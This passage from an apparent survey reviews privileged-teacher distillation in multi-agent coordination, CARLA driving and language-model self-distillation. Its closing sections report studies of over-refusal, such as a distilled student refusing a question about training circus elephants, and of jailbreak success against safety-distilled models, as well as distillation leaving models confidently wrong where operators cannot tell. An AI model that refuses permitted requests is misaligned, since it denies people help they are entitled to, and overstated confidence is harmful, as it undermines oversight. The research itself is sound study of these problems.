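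This is good evidence that MoSDOT repairs the teacher's fault. The test doesn't measure the gap left by product policies, because all eight combinations of landmarks are acceptable, so independent choices can't clash. It also doesn't check whether agents collide on the way.

### One random signal for the whole team

To close the remaining gap, *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* gives every agent the same random signal h when it acts:

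π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = E_h[π₁(a₁ | o₁, h) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ, h)]

Given the shared signal h, the agents choose independently, but averaging over h makes their actions statistically dependent. A single shared bit reproduces the XOR target exactly, and choosing among K joint modes takes log₂K bits, rounded up. Adding the signal while keeping the same teacher concentrated the students' actions on the two valid pairs. The agents do not need to communicate, since each can compute h from a common seed and a step counter.

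At the doorway, two robots with the same list of random bits could let A go first on a 0 and B on a 1, and would never collide. They would still disagree with the expert half the time, since only a message that reveals the priority bit can lower that rate. The robots must also stay synchronised, because if one counter slips and they read unrelated entries, they choose independently at random again and collide in a quarter of encounters.

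Sharing a random signal can't make a team safer than its best fixed rule. The team's failure probability is an average over the possible signals, so some fixed sequence of signals does at least as well. In the doorway example, "A always goes first" is such a rule. A random signal is more useful when the team needs variety, such as giving both robots a fair turn.

### Where MoSDOT wins and loses

On 15 datasets of StarCraft battles, MoSDOT averaged 16.7 points, while MAC-Flow and the diffusion method DoF both averaged 15.6. In a newer version with random starting positions and unit types, MoSDOT averaged 11.9, MAC-Flow 13.1 and DoF 14.0. MoSDOT trailed by the most in a ten-against-ten battle, where it scored 9.4 and DoF scored 14.6.

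The paper suggests that the ten-against-ten records were too varied to group. MoSDOT found almost one mode for every two records there, so its modes were little more than individual examples. That doesn't explain the result in a five-against-five battle, where MoSDOT found only one mode for every 84 records and still scored lower than DoF (9.7 against 12.0).

In a continuous game where agents cover landmarks and avoid each other, MoSDOT averaged 82.6 against MAC-Flow's 65.8. Its largest gain was on data from random behaviour, where it scored 75.9 and the next best method scored 34.4. On expert data it scored 104.4, behind ICQ, which has no generative teacher and scored 114.9. These scores combine coverage and collisions into one return so, as with CESMA, they can't show whether the students were physically safer.

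### MAGPO: a teacher that stays within the students' reach

MoSDOT uses the joint behaviour in the records as it is. MAGPO, developed by Li and colleagues, repeatedly resets the central teacher policy to match its students. This is meant to keep the teacher from adopting strategies that the students cannot express.

In one example, three agents must name integers that add up to 10. The central policy lets them choose in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 at random, the second picks 3, and the third picks whatever number completes the sum. After distillation, the first and third agents each pick 3 or 4 independently, so the team succeeds only half the time. The distilled agents could fully reproduce a central policy that always picked 4, 3 and 3.

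The proof that the students' return never falls starts just after a reset, when the central policy equals theirs. The central policy then shifts probability towards joint actions with higher value. The students minimise their KL divergence to this target, in the direction that ruled out the coin flips at the doorway. Because they could keep their old policy, their new one must fit the target at least as well. The proof shows that its return is then at least as high. This argument requires both exact minimisation and full observation.

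The practical version offers less protection because it trains each student on the earlier agents' actions from the central policy's own runs. If the target were an almost deterministic version of the doorway expert, half of B's training examples would come after A had gone and half after A had waited, so B's best response would again be a coin flip. MAGPO therefore also limits how far the central policy can drift from the students, by keeping the ratio of its action probabilities to theirs between 1/δ and δ.

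Li and colleagues built CoordSum to test the same kind of coordination. All agents see a target and the step number. In each of 100 steps, every agent picks an integer. They earn 2 points if the integers add up to the target, but only 1 if an opponent also guesses the first agent's number from that agent's past choices. The table includes MAPPO, which trains local policies directly without a teacher.

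| Agents | Choices per agent | Largest target | Central policy (Sable) | Plain distillation | MAGPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 153.7 | 112.0 | 153.1 | 156.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 125.0 | 76.3 | 156.6 | 158.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 48.4 | 19.6 | 157.6 | 142.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 100 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 129.9 | 127.3 |

The first row gives the clearest comparison, because the central policy is strong and plain distillation loses more than a quarter of its score. In the last two rows the central policy is poor, so distillation is not the only cause of the students' low scores. MAPPO's wins in the first two rows suggest that a team sometimes doesn't need a teacher.

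MAGPO beat every other method with decentralised execution on 32 of the 43 tasks, and on 20 of them it also beat every method that keeps central control. The best value of δ varied by task. A tight limit helped in the five-agent CoordSum task but hindered learning in a warehouse task where the central policy was easier to copy. The results are returns and success rates, with no separate count of accidents.

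### When one agent stops following the plan

Even a team that reproduces every joint action correctly may be unprepared for a member that departs from the plan. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that privately recommends an action to each agent. It learns from an expert mediator, and they compare the two in two ways:

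- The value gap is the most that any agent loses under the learned recommendations, compared with the expert's, when everyone obeys.
- The regret gap compares temptations to disobey. A mediator's regret is the most that any agent could gain by deviating from its recommendations, and the gap is the learned mediator's regret minus the expert's.

Tang and colleagues prove that the first can be zero while the second grows in proportion to episode length. In their example, obedient agents never enter a certain state, but an agent that deviates at the first step does. The expert's recommendations in that state would make the deviation unprofitable. The demonstrations don't include that state, so a learned mediator can match the expert everywhere else and still give recommendations there that reward the deviator for the rest of the episode.

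An expert controlling agents A and B at a doorway might likewise stop A whenever B enters out of turn. B never does this in the demonstrations, so A's student could copy every demonstrated action and still drive into B. B might enter out of turn strategically or because its throttle is stuck. Regret counts only what the deviating agent gains, so a small regret gap would not guarantee that its teammates are safe.

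BLADES, one of the paper's two remedies, extends DAgger by running the team under every possible deviation by every agent and asking the expert what to recommend in the resulting states. If the learner's error in those states is at most ε, the regret gap is at most on the order of u·T·ε. Recoverability now has to hold while an agent is deviating. The paper gives a car crash as an example of a mistake that violates it.

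Behaviour cloning has a bound larger by a factor of 1/β, where β is the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any state. If the expert spends a thousandth of its time in its least-visited state, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. The other remedy, MALICE, avoids this factor by reweighting the demonstrations, but requires the expert to have visited every state.

Tang and colleagues leave practical versions of both algorithms to future work. One obstacle is the number of deviations, because each one specifies a response to every recommendation in every state. With only ten states and two actions, each agent has more than a million possible deviations. A designer could train against a few likely faults, such as a robot that always goes or one that stops in the doorway, but the guarantee would then cover only those faults.

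## Driving in simulation: experts that react to what the student cannot see

In a driving simulator, the expert can read the exact position and speed of every car and pedestrian, including those hidden from every camera on the student's car. Much of the research on such experts uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving.

### Learning by Cheating

The best-known version of this method is *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). Its expert received a top-down map of nearby lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned by behaviour cloning from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student received one forward-facing camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". The student first copied the expert on the autopilot's recorded drives, then continued with DAgger.

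An expert of this kind can also label one image several times, once for each possible command, so the student learns how to turn left and right from the same approach to a junction. On navigation routes in an unfamiliar town and weather, a student that copied the autopilot directly reached its goal in 20% of trials. Putting the expert between the autopilot and the student did not help by itself (16%). DAgger raised the success rate to 64%, labels for every command raised it to 96%, and the two together raised it to 100%. The improvement therefore came from being able to query the expert about any state and any command.

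That benchmark counted a trial as a success even if the car hit something on the way. Chen and colleagues counted infractions separately and, in most conditions, found at least ten times fewer than for the best earlier system. They also used NoCrash, a benchmark that counts a serious collision as a failure. In dense traffic, again in a new town and new weather, the student succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 67% for the earlier system. In a later version of CARLA, with different graphics and pedestrian behaviour, the student succeeded in only 39% of trials and the expert, with its perfect map, in 45%. Even a perfect copy of the expert would therefore have failed in more than half of the trials.

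The approach spread well beyond city driving. *TerraTransfer* (2026) lists walking robots, agile flight, robot hands and off-road driving among the approach's uses. It is popular partly because it reduces the computation needed for training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning takes too much computation for a large network that processes images, but is practical for a small expert that receives a list of positions.

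For several years, better experts produced better students, so researchers tried to make experts drive as well as possible. By 2025 this had stopped working. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite scored 73 out of 100 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, while TFv5, a leading student trained on its driving, scored 23. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) traced part of this gap to differences in the information available to the expert and the student.

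### A hidden child, a narrow gap and an unannounced exit

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "visibility asymmetry" for an expert that reacts to things outside the student's view. Suppose a child is about to step out from behind a parked bus. PDM-Lite reads the child's position from the simulator and brakes while the student's cameras still show only a bus. If there is a child behind one bus in 50, the student receives 49 labels to drive on for every label to brake, and it learns to pass buses at full speed. As at the doorway, more demonstrations only add more of these contradictory labels. The expert's early braking probably also keeps useful examples out of the data, because the car has already slowed by the time the child comes into view.

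"Uncertainty asymmetry" means that the expert knows the state of traffic more precisely than the student does. Suppose a left turn across oncoming traffic takes four seconds and the nearest car is 60 metres away. At 50 km/h that car arrives after 4.3 seconds, and at 60 km/h after 3.6 seconds. The expert knows the speed exactly, so it turns in the first case and waits in the second. A student that misjudges speeds by 10 km/h can't tell the two cases apart, but it learns from the expert that such narrow gaps are acceptable. More demonstrations add more successful turns through narrow gaps without making the student's sensors more precise. The project page for *LEAD* shows a similar problem in clear conditions, where a student trained on an expert with small safety margins brakes too late and hits a pedestrian.

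The third mismatch, "intent asymmetry", concerns the route. An expert that follows a detailed route moves over early when it must cross a lane to reach an exit. The student receives only a single target point ahead, which may not indicate the manoeuvre until the last moment. It learns to steer straight towards the point. When the point lies in the next lane, the student may swerve towards it despite a vehicle in the way, even on an open road in good weather. In the demonstrations, heading for the target is nearly always safe because the expert has already planned a path around the obstacles. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore reinforce the shortcut.

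### A more cautious expert and a clearer route

LEAD is a modified version of PDM-Lite. It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking into account darkness and bad weather, and responds only to traffic lights visible to the cameras. It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of the pedestrian's pixels are visible.

Limiting the expert's information makes its labels consistent, but it does not make them safe. An expert that ignores the hidden child drives past the bus at normal speed, and so does a student that copies it. The expert must therefore also slow down when it cannot see enough. The LEAD expert slows down before junctions with a blocked view, in narrow streets lined with parked cars, and in rain, fog or darkness. Like listening at the tiger's door, slowing down because of poor visibility is something a fully informed expert never demonstrates.

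In their *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues report that these reductions total at most 1.75 metres per second. Where the limit is 30 km/h, the expert can therefore still drive at 23.7 km/h. With firm braking at 7 m/s², this lower speed shortens the braking distance from about 5.0 to 3.1 metres, which could be enough to avoid hitting the child.

Other changes give the student more room for error in judging speed. During turns across traffic, LEAD doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles when it checks for a collision. It keeps at least 6 metres from bicycles instead of 1, and its top speed in urban junctions falls from about 64 to 25 km/h.

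Nguyen and colleagues also changed the student. TFv5 processed the target point late, in a small component that had little information about the rest of the scene. Its successor, TFv6, combines the target point with the sensor data earlier, so the network can take obstacles into account. TFv6 also receives three target points (the previous, current and next) instead of one.

### How much each change contributed

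The table shows the average driving score of three training runs as the changes accumulate. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. A driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction.

| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5, taught by PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Taught by LEAD instead | 34.1 | 84.9 |
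| Target point combined with the scene earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Radar added | 42.6 | 90.0 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller image network | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| Tuned steering controller | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| Larger image network (final TFv6) | 62.9 | 95.3 |

The second row provides the clearest evidence because only the expert changed, while the student's design and the amount of data stayed the same. The score on the long routes rose by half. However, LEAD's expert is more cautious than PDM-Lite as well as having less information, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. A slower expert with full information might have produced some of the same improvement.

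On both benchmarks, about half of the total gain came from changes to the expert and the route input, and the rest came from radar, data, tuning and network size.

### Safety and distance travelled

A serious accident can be hard to detect from a driving score alone. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without harming anyone.

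Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted infractions per 100 kilometres, including collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. The counts generally fell when LEAD replaced PDM-Lite and fell again with the better route input. Route deviations, however, rose after the second change because the student no longer steered sharply back towards its target point after leaving the route.

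On Town13, a large map that the students had not seen in training, safety and distance travelled changed in opposite directions. The map's routes average 12.4 kilometres.

| Driver | Route completed | Infraction factor | Infraction factor adjusted for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 50.2% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| TFv6 | 39.7% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| PDM-Lite | 83.4% | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Higher factors mean fewer or less serious infractions. TFv6 completed less of the route than TFv5, which gave it fewer chances to commit infractions, but it was still safer after the adjustment for distance. It remained far behind the expert in both safety and route completion.

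Bench2Drive's success rate comes closer to measuring the probability of failure, since it counts only routes completed without an infraction. The final TFv6 succeeded on 86.8% of routes and LEAD's expert on 96.6%. The student therefore failed almost four times as often, although their driving scores differ by less than two points. Some of the student's failures involve no collision, so its accident rate must be lower than 13.2%.

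TFv6 learned by behaviour cloning alone, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to errors that compound once the car leaves the expert's path. In a version with cameras all around the car, adding LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, also raised the success rate from 79.5% to 85.6%.

### What a less informed expert costs

LEAD's restrictions barely worsened its own driving. On Longest6 v2 it matched PDM-Lite's score of 73, although it completed 93% of the distance, compared with PDM-Lite's 100%. On Bench2Drive its success rate was higher than PDM-Lite's 92.3%.

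In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found a larger drawback but still trained a better student. They used DAgger to improve SimLingo, a camera-based model that had learned from PDM-Lite. About 80% of SimLingo's failed Bench2Drive routes involved collisions. Their expert could react only to road users within the student's field of view, but it could also swerve where PDM-Lite would only brake. It took over near the last moment at which it could still find a way to avoid a crash.

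| Expert | Expert's success rate | Success rate of the student after DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| RoG-DAgger's expert | 81.8% | 73.5% |

SimLingo initially succeeded on 67.3% of routes, so DAgger with the stronger expert raised its driving score by almost three points but did not raise its success rate. This fits the theory that more labels cannot remove disagreements caused by missing information. But the comparison also changes the takeover rule and the available manoeuvres. When Zhong and colleagues removed only the restriction on the expert's view, success fell from 73.5% to 69.9%, which is better evidence that the restriction itself helps.

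They also checked whether PDM-Lite's advice shortly before a collision would have prevented it. In about 30% of the sampled moments, following the advice still led to a predicted crash, so a student trained on those labels learns a response that doesn't work.

Another option is to keep the expert's full information and adjust its influence according to the student's uncertainty. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, tried this in a simple highway simulator, measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between several prediction networks. With half of the nearby vehicles hidden at each step, the networks soon agreed with one another because they had learned to predict only what the student would observe. The expert's influence therefore fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. A fixed schedule that gradually reduced the expert's influence earned more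 reward (116.5 compared with 89.2), although each figure averages only three runs. Low disagreement is thus weak evidence that nothing is hidden from the student.

*Pictura* (2026) avoids the mismatch by using no expert. Its driving policy learns from rendered camera views by reinforcement learning, so it never has to copy a decision based on something it cannot see.

### Familiar scripts and unfamiliar hazards

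High CARLA scores can reflect familiarity with the simulator. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, point out that the usual benchmarks test models on the same kinds of scenario they were trained on. They built 100 pairs of routes in which the second route changes one thing about the first, such as replacing a pedestrian crossing the road with an animal. On the altered routes, the success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8%. TFv5's rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

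Missing information does not explain all of this. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects, fell from 85% to 58%. In one construction scene, its score dropped from perfect to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. It seems to have learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane. A rule-based expert extended to handle the new scenes succeeded on 95.3% of them, so nearly all were solvable.

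*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of TFv6 on the kind of hazards LEAD was meant to address. The model's driving score fell from 94.7 on Bench2Drive to 40.0 on the paper's 100 routes. The table gives the percentage of routes with at least one collision.

| Hazard | Routes | TFv6 | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 36% | 45% |
| Pedestrians crossing unexpectedly | 10 | 70% | 50% |
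| Hidden pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | 15 | 60% | 40% |

TFv6 did worse than SimLingo on routes with hidden road users, even though its expert had been adapted to the student's view. They differed by only three routes out of 15, and the two models have different sensors and designs, so this is weak evidence against LEAD's approach. The result is much stronger evidence that the adaptation did not make the student safe where its view was blocked. Sahu and colleagues do not report how an expert performs on these routes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions were avoidable.

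In one scene, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. The child was visible to TFv6's cameras for 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car braked, then accelerated again and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. The student did not brake consistently even though it had at least some of the information it needed.

### From CARLA to recordings of real roads

Nguyen and colleagues also trained LTFv6, a camera-only relative of TFv6, on real driving data with and without additional CARLA images. The CARLA images raised its score modestly on all three benchmarks, from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark. The researchers used CARLA's labels for objects and roads but left out the expert's driving, so these gains concern only perception, and the experiment does not test whether LEAD's caution transfers to real roads.

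These benchmarks score short plans made from recorded scenes, so the student's own steering never affects its situation for long, which can hide failures. In *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, but passed only 9–68% of turns when they drove continuously in photorealistic simulators built from real recordings. DAgger also helped in this setting, raising the pass rate of a small lane-keeping model from 51% to 76% in one of the simulators. The recorded human drivers passed every turn.

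Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, applied privileged distillation to LTFv6 in one of these simulators. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning on maps and the exact positions and speeds of surrounding traffic, then had it label the states that the student reached. The student's overall score rose from 26.5% to 41.8%, and the average distance between infractions rose from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres. But the share of scenes with an at-fault collision more than doubled, from 10.2% to 23.4%. The improved student may have met more traffic because it drove farther, or it may have copied manoeuvres that depend on the expert's exact knowledge of other cars. A second student, VaVAM, improved on both measures, with its at-fault collisions falling from 18.6% to 13.5%.

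## Language-model agents taught by a teacher with hidden information

Language models can learn in the same way as the driving students. The teacher's input includes extra information, such as the answer to a problem, the location of an object in a simulated house or a page of safety rules, and the student has to act without it. The teacher need not be a stronger model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one, and that extra information improves that judgement.

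The student's history is now the text so far, including the request, any tool results and the student's own output. The student's action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, for an agent, a whole command.

### LEAP: corrections from a teacher that knows where things are

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduced an early example, LEAP. The teacher was GPT-4o and the main student was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, both now far behind the state of the art. In the text game ALFWorld, the student had 30 actions to complete a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. LEAP uses DAgger's training loop, except that the teacher corrects only the games the student fails. For each failed game, the teacher receives the student's history, the locations of the objects and the best actions. It then writes a better action and a reason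 for it at each step that needs correcting.

This departs from the theory, because DAgger's guarantee requires labels for all the states the student visits. A student that does something dangerous but still wins the game gets no correction.

In terms of cost, the paper's bound is:

J(student)/T ≤ J(expert)/T + u·(ε_R + γ)

Here u is the recoverability and γ is the average regret, which shrinks with training. The realisability gap, ε_R, is the average distance between the informed expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy that uses only the history. It corresponds to the floor in DAgger's bound. Giving the expert more hidden information improves it but can widen this gap.

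Choudhury and Sodhi therefore define a constrained teacher. It stays as close as possible to the informed teacher while remaining within a KL divergence δ of what the same teacher would say without the hidden information. The realisability gap is then at most √(2δ). Solving the definition gives a weighted compromise between the two:

π_c(a) ∝ π(a | hidden state)^(1−w) · π(a | history)^w

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and increases as δ shrinks. (The paper's own formula omits a rescaling of the exponents, which makes the teacher more decisive than the definition implies.)

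In the tiger problem, suppose the informed teacher opens the door with the gold 99% of the time and listens 1% of the time. Without the hidden information, the same teacher listens 90% of the time and opens each door 5% of the time. The constrained teacher listens 30% of the time with w = 1/2 and 73% with w = 3/4, and it never opens the tiger's door. It can therefore demonstrate the caution that a fully informed expert leaves out. But if the informed teacher never listens, the constrained teacher never listens either, for any w below 1.

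The bound is too weak to guarantee safety in practice. With u = 1 and 30 steps, keeping the realisability term below one percentage point of failure probability requires δ below about 0.00000006. Choudhury and Sodhi could not enforce any particular δ because they had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities. Instead, they told the teacher to use the hidden information without giving it away. For example, when a student searched drawers one by one for a phone that was on a desk, the teacher replied that it would be quicker to check desks first because phones are often there, which is advice the student can also follow in a house it has never seen.

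On unfamiliar ALFWorld games, the student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.8%, and the average number of actions fell from 18.6 to 11.3. Its score on an online shopping task rose from 29.4 to 61.8, and a larger student improved from 60.3% to 71.8% on command-line tasks. GPT-4o scored 65.7%, 58.4 and 71.3% on the three tasks, so the students outperformed it on all of them, though by only 0.5 points on the last. However, GPT-4o had no hidden information in that comparison, whereas the bound compares the student with the informed teacher. When the Llama model acted as its own informed teacher, it also reached 91.8% on ALFWorld, so the hidden information probably mattered more there than the teacher's ability.

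Choudhury and Sodhi also wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each encouraging more use of the hidden information than the one before. After one round, the student's success rate was 73.1% with the version that encouraged this least, 91% with the middle version and 5.2% with the version that encouraged it most. In that last case, the student did far worse than before the corrections began. Its teacher had chosen correct actions but justified them with facts that the student could not observe.

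### A model that teaches itself

Much of the work of 2026 uses one model in both roles. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this method, called on-policy self-distillation. The student writes an answer y to a problem x. A copy of the model receives the same problem plus hidden context c, such as a worked solution. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in the student's answer it gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then reduces the difference:

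loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Some versions reverse the order of the two distributions. If the teacher, rather than the student, writes y, the same formula gives the behaviour-cloning version, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out.

The method is popular because it gives feedback on every token. In its original tests on mathematics, it matched reinforcement learning while using one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for reinforcement learning.

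Missing information still sets a floor on the student's loss. *DemoPSD* (2026) expresses this floor as the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, given everything the student can see. Late in training, the student may start to memorise which solution belongs to which problem, which lowers the loss but does not help with new problems.

### Students that stop checking

A teacher that is given the answer has no reason to express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 100 mathematics problems.

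| What the model sees besides the problem | Score | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained two students by behaviour cloning, each on 800 correct answers. The student whose examples came from the unaided model scored 51.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition, close to its starting level of 54.8%. The student whose examples came from the model with the full solution scored 20.2%. Both sets of answers were correct, but the model wrote the second set with a confidence that depended on information the student would not have.

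Performance on the same competition still fell by about 40% when the student trained on its own answers with the full solution as hidden context. Kim and colleagues also penalised the words of doubt during ordinary reinforcement learning, without any teacher. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that losing these words causes part of the harm.

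The harm depends on the task. Self-distillation worked well on a chemistry dataset with only six main question types. In mathematics, training on up to 128 problems quickly produced high training scores and answers up to eight times shorter, but performance on unfamiliar problems fell most when the training set was smallest. A developer who tests only on familiar tasks could therefore mistake the model's loss of self-checking for greater efficiency.

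The student's performance also depends on what the teacher sees. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which students scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no hidden information, 59.5 when it saw the final answer and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step. Robert and Qader suggest that hidden information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will have when deployed. They rank the final answer as the riskiest kind, but caution that the evidence only partly supports their full ranking.

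For an agent, the equivalent failure is to act without looking something up, because the teacher already knew what the search would find. Words of doubt are only indirect evidence of this, and LEAP's count of actions does not distinguish efficient searches from skipped checks. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) tests search agents more directly. At a given step, it selects a relevant fact from the known evidence, hides its value and has the student state a conclusion 32 times. The conclusions indicate what the student could have known at that point.

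### Confidence without the evidence for it

Some models output a probability that their answer is right, which an operator could use to decide which answers a person should check. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the teacher's chance of success cannot be the right target for the student's confidence when the hidden context carries extra information about success. The student can at best estimate the average chance of success over all the contexts consistent with its input. If the teacher's contexts are chosen because they help, the teacher's chance of success is also too high on average.

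The paper tests two self-distillation methods on two models and two tasks. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so overconfidence, which the paper measures as confidence minus accuracy, shrank in all eight. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points with one method and to 12.9 with the other.

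The stronger evidence of harm is that distillation can make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On tool-use tasks, the untrained Qwen model gave a correct answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in 39.6% of pairs. After distillation from a teacher that saw demonstrations, this fell to 8.5%. The student's average confidence was 99.6% and its accuracy was 67.6%, so an operator could hardly have used its confidence to find the third of answers that were wrong. The other model improved on the same measure, from 35.1% to 50.3%.

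Their remedy, CaOPD, has the student attempt each problem several times and replaces the teacher's stated confidence with the student's success rate. On the tool-use tasks, the Qwen student's average confidence fell to 69.9%, close to its accuracy of 70.6%, and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 55.5%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that a student's confidence follows the label it was trained on, even outside the training domain.

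Misplaced certainty can also have causes other than hidden context. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested students distilled without hidden context from a reasoning model. The students declined to answer only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended.

### Do refusals survive?

Several studies measured safety behaviour directly, usually with a teacher that receives safety instructions. A fixed instruction is the same in every episode, unlike the answer to a problem, so a student can in principle learn it completely, with no imitation gap.

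*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this case with its method, OPSA. The teacher receives one set of instructions for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. The student has to distinguish the two kinds of request itself, so only ambiguous requests should create a gap between teacher and student. To choose the instructions for harmful requests, Fu, Yu and colleagues measured how often each candidate turned an unsafe answer from the untrained model into a safe one. Instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

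The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, which trains on fixed answers that the model wrote when given safety instructions. Its percentages are averages over three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless requests refused: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
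| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

A student can learn safe behaviour from a teacher without ever seeing the teacher's instructions. Training on the student's own answers usually worked better and preserved an average of 3.0 points more reasoning ability. However, the methods also treat harmless requests differently in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whose answers the student learned from.

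Only 0.7% of attempts to attack the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B with human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the 159 harmful behaviours tested. An average over attempts can thus hide a high probability of eventual failure, just as an average over time steps can. Against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

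In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of hidden context given to the teacher of a model that handles images and text. When the teacher saw a reference answer, the student's safety scores fell on four of six benchmarks and rose on the other two. When the teacher saw a written set of safety principles, the scores rose on all six, but the student's answers were judged more helpful than the original model's in only 25% of comparisons on one benchmark and 22% on another. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model explained the methods and warned that they were abusive, while the student began by refusing to help.

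Wen and colleagues trace this to the teacher, whose answers became short and cautious once it saw the principles. The student copied a teacher that was already too restrictive. Training used the direction of KL divergence that penalises the student for saying things the teacher would not. *PolicyAlign* (2026) recommends this direction for safety because it discourages violations. Adding a KL term in the opposite direction where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness but lost most of the safety gain.

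In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered towards refusal rejected nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its students did not over-refuse. The safety a student learns may not survive later training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning distilled students on mathematics and then attacking them. Students that the teacher had trained on their own answers resisted best, while those trained on the teacher's answers could be less resistant than a student with ordinary safety training.

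### Where the imitation bounds lose their grip

DAgger's theorem can bound the probability of failure only if its cost marks the unsafe states. LEAP measured task success, and Kim and colleagues measured correct answers, so neither defines such a cost. Fu and colleagues come closer, because they use a classifier to mark each finished answer as harmful or not. But the resulting failure rate applies only to a particular set of requests. An attacker changes those requests, so the student starts from different states, which the bound does not cover.

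Recoverability is also hard to establish, since a student that has already written out dangerous instructions cannot take them back. The nearest measurement is the "teacher rescue rate" in *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is the probability that an answer ends up safe if the student writes the first t tokens and the teacher writes the rest. It equals one minus the failure probability of a hybrid policy from DAgger's proof. At t = 0 it is the teacher's probability of a safe answer, and at full length it is the student's, so the total fall is the student's excess failure probability over the teacher's. But the rate averages over the student's answers, while u depends on the worst token in the worst state.

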